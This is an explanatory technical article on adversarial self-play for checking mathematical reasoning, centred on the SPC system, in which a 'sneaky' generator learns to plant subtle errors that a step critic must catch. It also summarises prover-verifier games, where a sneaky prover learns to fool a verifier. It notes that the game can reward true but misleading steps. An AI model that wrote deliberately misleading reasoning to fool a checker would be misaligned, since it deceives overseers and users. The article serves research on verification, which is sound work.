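# Sneaky-step generators and step critics: adversarial self-play for checking mathematical reasoning

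## Step-by-step solutions, and why step checking is hard to teach

A step critic is a language model that reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem and judges whether a given step is correct. Training one takes many examples of wrong steps, and people who can reliably find such steps are expensive. Adversarial self-play produces the examples with a second language model, the sneaky generator, which rewrites correct steps so that they are subtly wrong. The critic tries to catch the errors, and both models learn from the result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the best-known system of this kind, Self-Play Critic (SPC), from two copies of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

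A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. When asked for a worked solution, it writes its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Models get more problems right this way, and readers can check the reasoning. The solver is the model that writes the solution, a step is one unit of the solution that a reader can judge right or wrong, and the partial solution is everything before that step.

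Most researchers cut solutions into steps at blank lines, so a step is roughly a paragraph. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that this can split a long derivation in the middle, and that where the steps fall depends on how freely a model uses line breaks. To make the steps comparable in size, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model redo the breaks in *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error.

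### Right answers from wrong steps

Checking a final answer is easy when an answer key exists: a program compares the two. Checking the steps is a different job, because a wrong step can still end in the right answer. Take the problem of finding the sum of the solutions of x² − 6x + 8 = 0. A solver might write:

1. The left side factors as (x − 1)(x − 5).
2. So the solutions are x = 1 and x = 5.
3. Their sum is 6.

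The answer, 6, is correct, but step 1 is wrong because (x − 1)(x − 5) is x² − 6x + 5. The correct factors are (x − 2)(x − 4), so the solutions are 2 and 4, which also add up to 6. A program that checks only the answer accepts this solution.

Such cases are common, especially on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Those solutions came from open models of 2024, but stronger models still produce such cases. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. *PRIME* (Wang,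 Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 17% of all responses to college-level science and engineering problems reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

The same distinction applies to training. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on only the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two, on GSM8K. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human worked solutions. But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% from the answer-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the imitation-trained model. Human raters judged the steps, and they disagreed often enough that these two figures are rough.

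Process supervision usually relies on a process reward model to judge steps, giving each one a score or a yes/no label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained at OpenAI that outputs the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so three steps at 0.9 each give about 0.73. A solver wrote many solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the top-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time. A reward model that learned only from final answers did worse at this selection. The two models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions.

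A score doesn't show what is wrong. In a written critique, the model gives its reasons and then a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes process reward models in both formats, one with only verdicts and one with a rationale before each verdict. SPC's critic writes a critique that summarizes the partial solution, discusses the newest step and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Chen and colleagues chose this format partly because a solver or a person can act on a reason, and partly because earlier work suggests that models judge better when they write out an analysis first.

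### Why step labels are scarce

PRM800K, the dataset behind the OpenAI reward model, is the largest human effort to label steps. Labellers marked each step in solutions to MATH problems as positive (correct, and making progress), neutral (acceptable, but not advancing the solution) or negative. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question test. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels, of which about 800,000 remained after filtering, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored well with the current reward model, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. PRM800K is still a standard resource, and SPC uses it to train its two models before self-play begins.

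Steps in harder mathematics take longer to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used over 500 hours of expert time to label 1,860 steps from olympiad-level solutions, an average of at least 16 minutes a step.

Labels also go out of date. Every solution in PRM800K comes from a single solver, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models write differently. Chen and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on PRM800K rejected 72.8% of the wrong steps in PRM800K's own test set. On DeltaBench, which holds long solutions from newer reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, it rejected only 26.8% of the wrong steps and accepted 90.1% of the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues report a similar fall for a much larger process reward model, whose score for finding the first error dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on their own set of solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5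 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. That set also has harder problems and stricter grading, so the change of solver probably explains only part of the drop.

The deeper difficulty is that individual steps have no answer key. Uesato and colleagues turned to human annotators because they knew of no program that could reliably judge intermediate steps, but annotators need a definition of a wrong step. Step 2 of the quadratic example follows properly from step 1, but it is false. Pandit and colleagues count it as wrong because it rests on an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues regard the status of such steps as debatable and ask only for the first error. Definitions also differ on gaps in an argument. ProcessBench treats a missing but necessary justification as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not call a plausible claim false merely because its support is incomplete. The same step can therefore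 have different labels in different datasets.

Experts using the same definition still disagree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level training and added up to two more when they disagreed, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed.

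An automatic substitute is to have a solver finish the solution many times from a given step, while a program counts how often it arrives at the right answer. This takes little human effort, but it measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A solver could well reach 6 every time from the bad factorisation above. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that these labels do not generalise beyond the model that wrote the completions. SPC uses a strict form of the same method to decide whether a rewritten step is really wrong.

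### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts, without example answers to copy. The model in training, called the policy, produces an output, some procedure turns that output into a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Trainers usually subtract a baseline, often the average reward, so that what counts is whether an output did better or worse than usual. If the average is 0.2, an output with reward 1 counts as +0.8 and one with reward −1 counts as −1.2. This makes the updates less noisy. A model under strong pressure toward a reward can drift into degenerate text that happens to score well, a hazard that *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference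 model, usually the policy's own starting point. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs y that the policy writes for a prompt x. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they part. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition: the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

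In self-play, the attempts are moves in a game against a copy of the model or another model that is learning at the same time. As one side improves, the other faces harder practice, and nobody has to write new exercises. The method became famous through AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that surpassed the best human players at Go. Researchers have since tried it with language models. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to lure the other into saying a secret word; models that practised it improved on reasoning tests. Every such game needs a way to decide who won. The rules do this in Go, but with language the winner is often unclear. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most of this work therefore stays with mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

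### The prover-verifier game

The "sneaky" role in SPC comes from a game about whole solutions. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed training a powerful but untrusted prover against a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover argues for an answer, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

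They were concerned with legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. When they rewarded a model only for right answers to grade-school problems, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became nearly unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They designed the game to prevent this. In each round, a small verifier first learns to score solutions, using examples that a program has marked right or wrong by their final answers. A much larger prover then trains against that verifier in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In both roles it is rewarded for solutions that score well with the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions must be right and the sneaky prover's must be wrong. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes the earlier provers' solutions, sneaky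 ones among them.

Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form. The sneaky prover's mistakes grew subtler. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, though this result came from a pilot study with admitted design flaws. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that such a prover might supply training material for critics.

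SPC uses a similar game but works one step at a time. A program can no longer decide the winner by looking up the final answer, because there is no answer key for individual steps. Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted a helpful prover whose work people could check, while SPC has no helpful prover and is meant to produce the critic. SPC's opponents are also more evenly matched, since they are the same size and start from the same model. In the OpenAI experiments, a verifier as large as the prover failed to become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the prover could anticipate its mistakes, though the team could not rule out badly chosen training settings. It is therefore not obvious in advance that SPC's critic should keep improving.

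A turn of the SPC game starts from a solution in which a solver reached the right answer. A program picks one step of that solution at random. The sneaky generator reads the problem, the partial solution and the chosen step, and rewrites the step to contain a subtle mistake. The solver then finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one, and the rewritten step is kept only if it ruins the solver's chances of reaching the right answer. The step critic reads the problem, the partial solution and the rewritten step, and writes a short critique that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". The critic wins the turn if it answers "incorrect", and otherwise the sneaky generator wins. The outcomes of many turns become the rewards for training both models.

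## The sneaky generator and the test of whether its step is wrong

The sneaky generator's prompt gives it the role of a mathematics teacher and tells it to turn a correct step into an incorrect one, with an error that a reader could easily miss. The generator first explains what the correct step does, then picks one of five error types and says how to apply it here so that the error is hard to notice. It then works through the change in detail and writes the incorrect step between two markers, so that a program can extract it. The solver and the critic receive the step without the plan.

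Chen and colleagues' prompt lists a few instances under most error types. The table gives one instance for each type, with a constructed example.

| Error type | Instance in the prompt | Constructed example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical error | Incomplete listing of factors | Listing the divisors of 12 as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 |
| Calculation error | Incorrect simplification | Writing (x − 3)² as x² − 9 |
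| Misunderstanding the conditions | Misreading what the problem requires | Counting all divisors when the problem wants only the even ones |
| Incorrect rule, formula or property | Incorrect identification of prime numbers | Treating 91, which is 7 × 13, as prime |
| Incorrect approach | Incomplete solution | Solving an equation with \|x\| only for positive x |

The types overlap. Writing (x − 3)² as x² − 9 could equally count as using a wrong formula. The overlap does little harm, because neither the completion test nor the rewards depend on which type the generator names. The list may keep the generator from making the same slip every time, but Chen and colleagues report no experiment without it.

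Their example converts the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The partial solution groups the binary digits in pairs from the right, and the correct step joins the corresponding base-4 digits into 1121. The generator selects a calculation error, plans to join the digits incorrectly, and writes 11121 instead, leaving the rest of the step almost unchanged.

### Training the first generator

The generator starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues taught it the task with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. They built the examples from PRM800K, which contains many pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, where labellers marked one step correct and the other incorrect.

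Such a pair contains a correct step and an incorrect one, but no plan for turning the first into the second. GPT-4 therefore received both steps, chose an error type and wrote the plan. It was instructed not to reveal that it had already seen the incorrect step. The generator isn't given an incorrect step during the game, so its training examples have to read as though the error came from the plan.

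This produced about 13,000 examples. In each, the input x is the problem, the partial solution and the correct step, and the output y is the plan followed by the incorrect step. Training minimises

−average of log π(y|x),

which means that it raises the probability the model gives to the example outputs. Chen and colleagues went through the examples three times and added a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

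The wrong steps in these examples were natural errors that an earlier version of GPT-4 had made while trying to solve problems, and people had marked them as wrong. Only the plans for making the errors were invented for the examples, so the generator begins by imitating real mistakes. SPC therefore relies on human step labels at the start, though the later rounds need no more of them.

Fine-tuning alone gives a fairly weak generator. Chen and colleagues report that only 21.5% of the first generator's rewrites made the solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fail, though the share rises in later rounds. They don't break down the other rewrites. Some were probably still correct, and others probably contained errors that the solver could fix.

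### A constructed example: the divisors of 72

As an invented example, suppose the problem is to find how many positive divisors 72 has, and the partial solution is the factorisation 72 = 2³ × 3².

The correct step is "Every divisor has the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ, where a is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and b is 0, 1 or 2. So there are (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12 divisors."

The generator writes that this step counts the choices for each exponent and multiplies them. It chooses the error type "incorrect rule, formula or property" and plans to multiply the exponents themselves. It keeps the opening words to make the change less obvious and drops the lists of values for a and b, which would reveal the error. It then outputs "Every divisor has the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. The exponents in the factorisation are 3 and 2, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 divisors."

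The new step leaves out the exponent 0. The product 3 × 2 counts only the divisors that are divisible by both primes, which are 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 72, and misses 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9. A reader who remembers only that the rule multiplies numbers based on the exponents could easily accept the step.

A person can see that this step is wrong, but SPC needs a program to check this. The program has the solver finish the solution, say, eight times from each version of the step. From the correct step, all eight completions end in 12. From the rewritten step, all eight might repeat the 6, and the pair would pass. But the solver might list the divisors as a check in one of the eight, count twelve and correct itself. The pair would then fail the test, even though the rewritten step is still wrong.

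### The completion test

Before SPC, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps by completing solutions from them. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A solver finished each solution eight times from a given step, and for the main training labels, the step counted as good if at least one completion reached the right answer. SPC applies the same standard to the rewritten step, which counts as wrong only if no completion succeeds.

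SPC adds a comparison with the original step. The solver that wrote the solution completes it N times from the original step and N times from the rewritten one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the rewrite never does. With N = 8, a pair with 8 correct completions from the original and 0 from the rewrite passes, but pairs with 8 and 1, or 5 and 0, fail.

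The comparison matters because a solver can fail for reasons unrelated to the step. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four small open models label the ProcessBench solutions by completing them eight times from each step. They then compared the first error according to these labels with the first error the experts had marked. Sometimes the completions failed too early, after a correct step, mostly on problems the solver rarely got right. SPC's 75% condition should remove many of these cases, because the solver must show that it can usually finish from that point when there is no error.

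The published description never gives a value for N. The documentation that Chen and colleagues released with their code covers the critic's training data, retraining and evaluation, but describes no script for rewriting steps or running the completion test. A reasonable guess is 4 or 8, because a 75% threshold fits a multiple of four and the team sampled four solutions per problem when sorting problems by difficulty. N affects both how often the result is due to chance and how much compute the test takes.

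The test takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 80 seconds of processor time per step. SPC has to complete two versions of each step, and only about a fifth of the first generator's rewrites defeat the solver. With N = 8, that means around 75 completions for every rewrite that passes. This is feasible for SPC because it needs thousands of pairs rather than a million, and because its solvers write fairly short solutions.

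### Choosing the problems

The completion test is useless on problems the solver never solves, because the original step would fail too. Chen and colleagues also saw little to learn from problems the solver nearly always gets right. For both reasons, they sorted the problems before the game began.

The problems come from the PRM800K training set, and the solvers are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The team first generated four solutions to each problem with each solver. They discarded the problem if all four answers were wrong, and labeled it medium if one or two were right and easy if three or four were. The same problem can therefore be medium for a 7B model and easy for a 32B one. Medium problems supply about 90% of the final data.

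Each solver then wrote 16 solutions to each medium problem, and the team reused the original four for each easy problem. A program picked one step for the generator to rewrite from every solution with a right answer. A step counts as "correct" if it belongs to such a solution and the solver usually reaches the right answer when continuing from it. This is a rather weak standard, because no person checks the step, and a false factorisation that happens to give the right sum would qualify.

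The difficulty filter makes the 75% condition harder to meet. On a medium problem, the solver succeeds only about a quarter to a half of the time from the beginning, but it must succeed at least three quarters of the time from the chosen step. This can happen if the partial solution already contains the hard part, so the surviving pairs probably come disproportionately from late in their solutions. Chen and colleagues don't report a breakdown by position.

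Late steps also give the solver less chance to recover from an error. In the base-4 example, the rewritten step already states the final answer, so the solver has little to do except repeat it. The completion test is most reliable on such steps because they state the wrong answer outright. But they give the critic less practice with errors whose effects appear only several steps later.

### Passing by luck

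*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the number of successes behind a completion label as a noisy observation of an underlying probability, since repeating the procedure could give a different number. The same applies to SPC's success count, where the relevant question is how often a rewritten step gets zero successes even though the solver can recover from it.

Let p be the probability that the solver reaches the right answer from the rewritten step. Each completion fails with probability 1 − p, so if the completions are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.2 and N = 4, that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

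| Chance of success from the rewritten step | All fail, N = 4 | All fail, N = 8 | All fail, N = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| p = 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| p = 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Four completions can't show that the solver "never succeeds" from a given step. If the solver recovers one time in five, there is still a good chance that all four completions fail and the step is counted as wrong.

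This is less of a problem than it looks, because a wrong step that passes by luck still has the right label. Luck does damage only when the rewritten step is actually correct. Suppose the generator has merely reworded the original, so that the solver's chance of success is the same p from both versions. For this harmless pair to pass at N = 4, the original has to succeed at least three times out of four and the rewrite has to fail four times out of four. The probability of both is

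[4p³(1 − p) + p⁴] × (1 − p)⁴.

Raising p increases the first factor and decreases the second, so their product peaks at about 2.3%, when p is close to 0.4. With N = 8, the maximum is below 0.1%. Comparing with the original therefore protects well against false labels caused by chance alone, even when N is small.

### What the label means

More completions would not remove the other source of error, which is that whether a step can still lead to the right answer is not the same as whether it is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that completion labels mix the goal of a value model, which is to predict eventual success, into the training of a process reward model. A sneaky step counts as valid if a particular solver failed to recover from it in N attempts.

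This definition can go wrong in two directions. In one, the solver repairs a wrong step, even once, and SPC drops the pair. The critic is then never trained on that error, and training counts the rewrite as a failure for the generator. But the critic receives no false label, which is an advantage over the method in *Math-Shepherd*, where a wrong step that the solver repairs goes into the training data as a correct one.

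A correct step that reliably misleads the solver is more troublesome. In the divisors problem, the generator might write, "Apart from 1 and 72 itself, 72 has 10 divisors." That is true, but a careless solver could take 10 as the final answer in every completion, and the pair would pass. A critic that correctly accepts the step then loses the turn, and the generator earns a reward. The game therefore gives the generator some incentive to write true but misleading steps, and trains the critic to reject them. The instruction to write an incorrect step and the penalty for moving away from the initial generator both discourage such steps. How often they occur is unknown, because Chen and colleagues report no human check of the steps that passed.

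The best available measurement of how well completion labels match human ones looks at single steps and does not use SPC's comparison. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used seven solvers to label steps from PRM800K's test set, counting a step as correct if any completion succeeded. The labels agreed with the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Two of the solvers also appear in SPC, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (61.0% agreement) and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (63.1%).

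SPC's error rate is probably much lower than these figures suggest, because SPC keeps only the pairs where the results are furthest apart, and much of the disagreement that Xie and colleagues found came from wrong steps that the solver had repaired. They had a second language model check whether each successful completion explicitly corrected the step, and they counted those that did as failures. With a 14B model doing this screening, agreement for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 61.0% to 71.0%. SPC would have discarded those repaired steps, and so lost them as practice material.

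### Why a better solver can make a worse test

A stronger solver improves the labels in one respect, because it fails less often after a correct step. But it is also better at noticing and fixing earlier errors, and the completion test does not detect an error that the solver fixes.

SPC's yield falls steeply as the solver gets better at recovering from wrong steps. If a solver recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time, the step passes the rewrite's half of the test 81% of the time at N = 4. If a better solver recovers from the same step half the time, the figure is 6%, even though the step is just as wrong. The errors that still pass are those the solver almost always misses and those that come too late for it to correct.

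Chen and colleagues want some selection of this kind, because they are looking for errors that affect whether a solver succeeds. A slip that every solver corrects in the next line is less important to catch. But a critic should also catch errors that leave the final answer intact, and the completion test tends to exclude these because it checks only final answers.

The results from *SCAN* fit this account. Ding and colleagues found that the stronger Qwen model located errors too late, or missed them, mostly on problems it could solve well. A Llama model's late and missed detections were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems. Among the seven solvers that Xie and colleagues tried, size brought little benefit. The 32B model's labels agreed with the human labels slightly less often than those of a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics.

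Xie and colleagues also show how such mistakes can end up in a trained model. In one solution that required the prime factors of 10101, a step treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A process reward model trained on completion labels gave the step 88.9 out of 100. A model trained on labels the researchers had screened for self-correction gave it 42.6.

Models that reason at length make the difficulty worse because they routinely check and revise earlier work. *Beyond the First Error* gives this as one reason wrong steps can look correct under completion labels. SPC's three solvers are older models that write short solutions and mostly continue from the steps they are given, which suits the completion test. A team repeating the experiment with current solvers might need to stop them from revisiting earlier steps, or accept that far fewer rewrites would pass.

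### Completions or a judge

Instead of the completion test, a strong language model could judge directly whether the rewritten step is wrong, which would take less computation. Chen and colleagues rejected this because model judges "inevitably introduce bias", and rejected human labelling because it takes too much work. They did not compare the completion test with a model judge.

Zhang and colleagues did make such a comparison for process reward models, and the judge's labels worked better. They labelled the steps of about 860,000 solutions twice, once by completion and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and tested both on ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy on solutions that have no errors. The model trained on completion labels averaged 40.1, and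 the one trained on the judge's labels averaged 46.5. A third model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, reached 56.5 with less than a third as much data.

The average combines very different results on easy and hard problems. Completion labels scored higher on grade-school problems (74.0 to 60.9) but lower on the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench (19.4 to 39.4). One likely reason is that a solver often fails on hard problems whether or not the step is correct, which SPC's 75% condition guards against. The comparison therefore weakens the case for using completions, but it doesn't settle the question for SPC, because SPC's rule is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

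Self-play gives another reason to use completions. If a judge decided which rewritten steps were wrong, the generator's best errors would be the most likely to fool it too, and they would be discarded as "not wrong". The critic could then learn to catch only the errors that the judge already catches. The completion test relies on the answer key rather than any model's opinion, so it can confirm an error that no available model would recognise. Later work has looked for other ways to decide whether a step is wrong, including Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and a fixed rule in a system called APRM.

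Zhang and colleagues combined completions with a judge, keeping only the solutions where both methods put the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the completion labels. In SPC, a judge added as a second check would have an easier task than the critic, because it could compare the rewritten step with the original. It might well catch a true but misleading step, such as the one about the ten divisors, which no number of completions would expose.

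## The critic, the rewards and the learning rule

The step critic receives only the problem, the partial solution and the newest step, not the original step or the answer key. Its prompt specifies a three-part critique: an analysis of the general idea behind the partial solution, a brief critique of the newest step based on this analysis, and a conclusion. The conclusion puts "correct" or "incorrect" between two markers so that a program can extract it. The verdict comes last so that the critic can base it on the analysis.

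In the base-4 example, the generator had changed 1121 to 11121. Chen and colleagues print the critique of this step, which describes the step as joining the base-4 digits obtained from the binary pairs, gives the correct result as 1121, and ends with the verdict "incorrect".

### Training the first critic

The critic starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, like the generator, and first needed example critiques to imitate. Reasoning models, which think at length before answering, had been better than ordinary chat models at finding errors in ProcessBench, but their critiques were long and repetitive and often ended without a clear verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to write long draft critiques of steps from PRM800K. GPT-4o then condensed each draft into the three-part form. They instructed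 GPT-4o to keep only analysis relevant to the newest step, to name the type of any error, and not to count an unfinished solution as an error.

The team then compared the verdicts with PRM800K's human labels and discarded the critiques that disagreed. About 21,800 remained, 9,400 on correct steps and 12,400 on wrong ones. The team had aimed for an equal mix, so the drafts were probably wrong more often about correct steps. This fits the drafting model's results on PRM800K's test set, where it accepted 67.3% of the correct steps and rejected 75.5% of the wrong ones. The team trained the critic on the remaining critiques by supervised fine-tuning, with the same settings as for the generator.

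### How far SPC does without human step labels

Both players in SPC start from PRM800K's human labels, so Chen and colleagues' description of it as "eliminating the need for manual step-level annotation" is true only of the rounds of self-play. The initial training accounts for about half of the critic's improvement on ProcessBench, raising its accuracy by 8.0 percentage points before self-play added another 6.9.

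The game also needs problems with known final answers, because the completion test counts right answers. These answers are much easier to obtain than step labels, but requiring them excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

A critic might not need the human labels even at the start. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reasons about each step before giving a verdict, and they took all of its step labels from completions. Their best 7B judge scored 61.9 at finding first errors in ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. The two models differ in more than their labels, however. No similar experiment exists for the sneaky generator, which used the human labels to learn what real mistakes look like.

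### The payoffs

Each player receives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The critic also judges steps that the generator has not changed, so there are five cases.

| Case | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rewritten step fails the completion test | −1 | None (the critic never sees the step) |
| Valid sneaky step, critic answers "incorrect" | −1 | +1 |
| Valid sneaky step, critic answers "correct" | +1 | −1 |
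| Genuine correct step, critic answers "correct" | None | +1 |
| Genuine correct step, critic answers "incorrect" | None | −1 |

When a sneaky step is valid, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) introduces a later system, APRM, that uses general-sum payoffs, where the two rewards need not sum to zero.

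To earn +1, the generator has to defeat both the solver and the critic. These aims conflict, because a glaring error ruins the solution but is easy to spot, while a harmless rewording gets past the critic but leaves the solution intact. There is no partial credit, so the generator is penalized as much for a subtle error that the critic catches as for a rewrite that changes nothing. SPC has no separate reward for staying close to the original step, so only the critic and the prompt push the generator toward subtle errors. *DUEL* (2026) describes a similar game with such a reward, in which one player writes a true claim and a slightly altered false claim about an image and earns a bonus if the two are close in meaning.

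The critic's reward depends only on its verdict. If it rejects the step with 11121 because of an imaginary mistake in how the digits are grouped, it still earns +1. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem is worse for critics than for solvers. A solver that reasons badly rarely arrives at the right number, but a critic has only two possible verdicts and is right half the time by guessing. The filter on the initial critiques had the same weakness because it also compared only verdicts.

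Training can also reward the critic's reasons. Yang and colleagues had the model revise a solution after reading a critique of it, and gave the critique extra reward if the revision reached the right answer. This improved both critiques and solutions, even with a single revision per critique. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a second check, on the critique itself, that greatly reduced invented errors. SPC could probably do something similar with little extra work, because the generator's plan already records which error it put into the step. A program could pass that plan to a model and ask whether the critique found the same error. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

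### Why the critic must also judge correct steps

If the critic saw only valid sneaky steps, it could win every turn by always answering "incorrect". The generator would then lose every turn and have nothing to learn from. The critic would also be useless in practice, since most steps in real solutions are correct.

The payoffs show how the mix affects the critic's choice. Suppose the critic considers a step wrong with probability w. Answering "incorrect" earns an average of

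w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1,

and answering "correct" earns 1 − 2w. "Incorrect" is therefore the better answer whenever w is above one half. When the critic can't tell whether a step is wrong, the best value for w is the share of wrong steps in its training data. If 80% of the steps are wrong, it earns an average of 0.6 by rejecting everything. If half of them are wrong, it earns 0, and only actually telling the two kinds apart brings in more.

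Experiments with other critics suggest that even a modest imbalance in the training data does harm. Xiong and colleagues normally trained their judge on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps. When 56.5% of the steps were correct instead, the 7B judge's score on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9. The judge became strongly biased toward accepting steps, and training became unstable. Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained critics of whole solutions on data with more wrong solutions than correct ones. Critique accuracy was 74.9% with the unbalanced data, 77.4% when they gave a larger reward for recognizing correct solutions, and 78.6% when they balanced the data.

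A small mathematical model in *Connect the Dots* (2026) suggests why the imbalance can do more damage than its size seems to justify. The model has two situations, each with its own best action. If one situation is more common, reinforcement learning first learns a general preference for that situation's best action. This preference can outweigh the evidence for the other action for a long time during training, even though the policy has all the information it needs to choose well. When the two situations are equally common, the preference never forms.

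It is hard to tell how well SPC meets this condition. Its initial critiques were 43% about correct steps and 57% about wrong ones. For the rounds of play, Chen and colleagues report a 1:1 ratio of critiques with positive rewards to critiques with negative rewards. A dataset in which 80% of the steps are wrong could still have that ratio. They say only that they mixed "some" correct steps with "some" sneaky ones. *DUEL* pairs every false claim with a true one, so its claims are balanced by design.

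A false step also counts as correct if its solution reaches the right final answer, so a critic that rejects the step receives −1.

A designer could bias the critic toward one verdict by making the rewards unequal. Yang and colleagues tried 0.8 for rejecting a wrong solution, 0.6 for accepting a right one and 0 for any mistake. Answering "incorrect" then has the higher expected reward once w, the probability that the solution is wrong, exceeds 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Their critic rejected more solutions, and swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect. SPC uses equal rewards, so a missed error counts as much as a false alarm.

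### The learning rule

SPC learns offline, meaning the models play many turns and training starts only after the results are collected. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), which describes another game with a critic, gives a practical reason for this. Generating text over several turns is slow, so producing new games for every small update would be inefficient. The critic trained on 6,400 critiques in the first round and 6,800 in the second, and the generator trained on 6,000 rewrites in each.

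For every example, x is the input and y is the text that the model wrote in response. For the critic, y is a critique. For the generator, it is a plan and a rewritten step. Chen and colleagues change the model's parameters in the direction

average of [ π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) × A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x) ],

where π is the model in training and π_old is the version that played the game. The last factor, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction that most quickly makes y more likely. A is the advantage, which determines whether the update makes y more likely or less likely, and how strongly:

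A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

R is the reward from the table of payoffs, b is the baseline, π_ref is the initial policy and β is 0.1.

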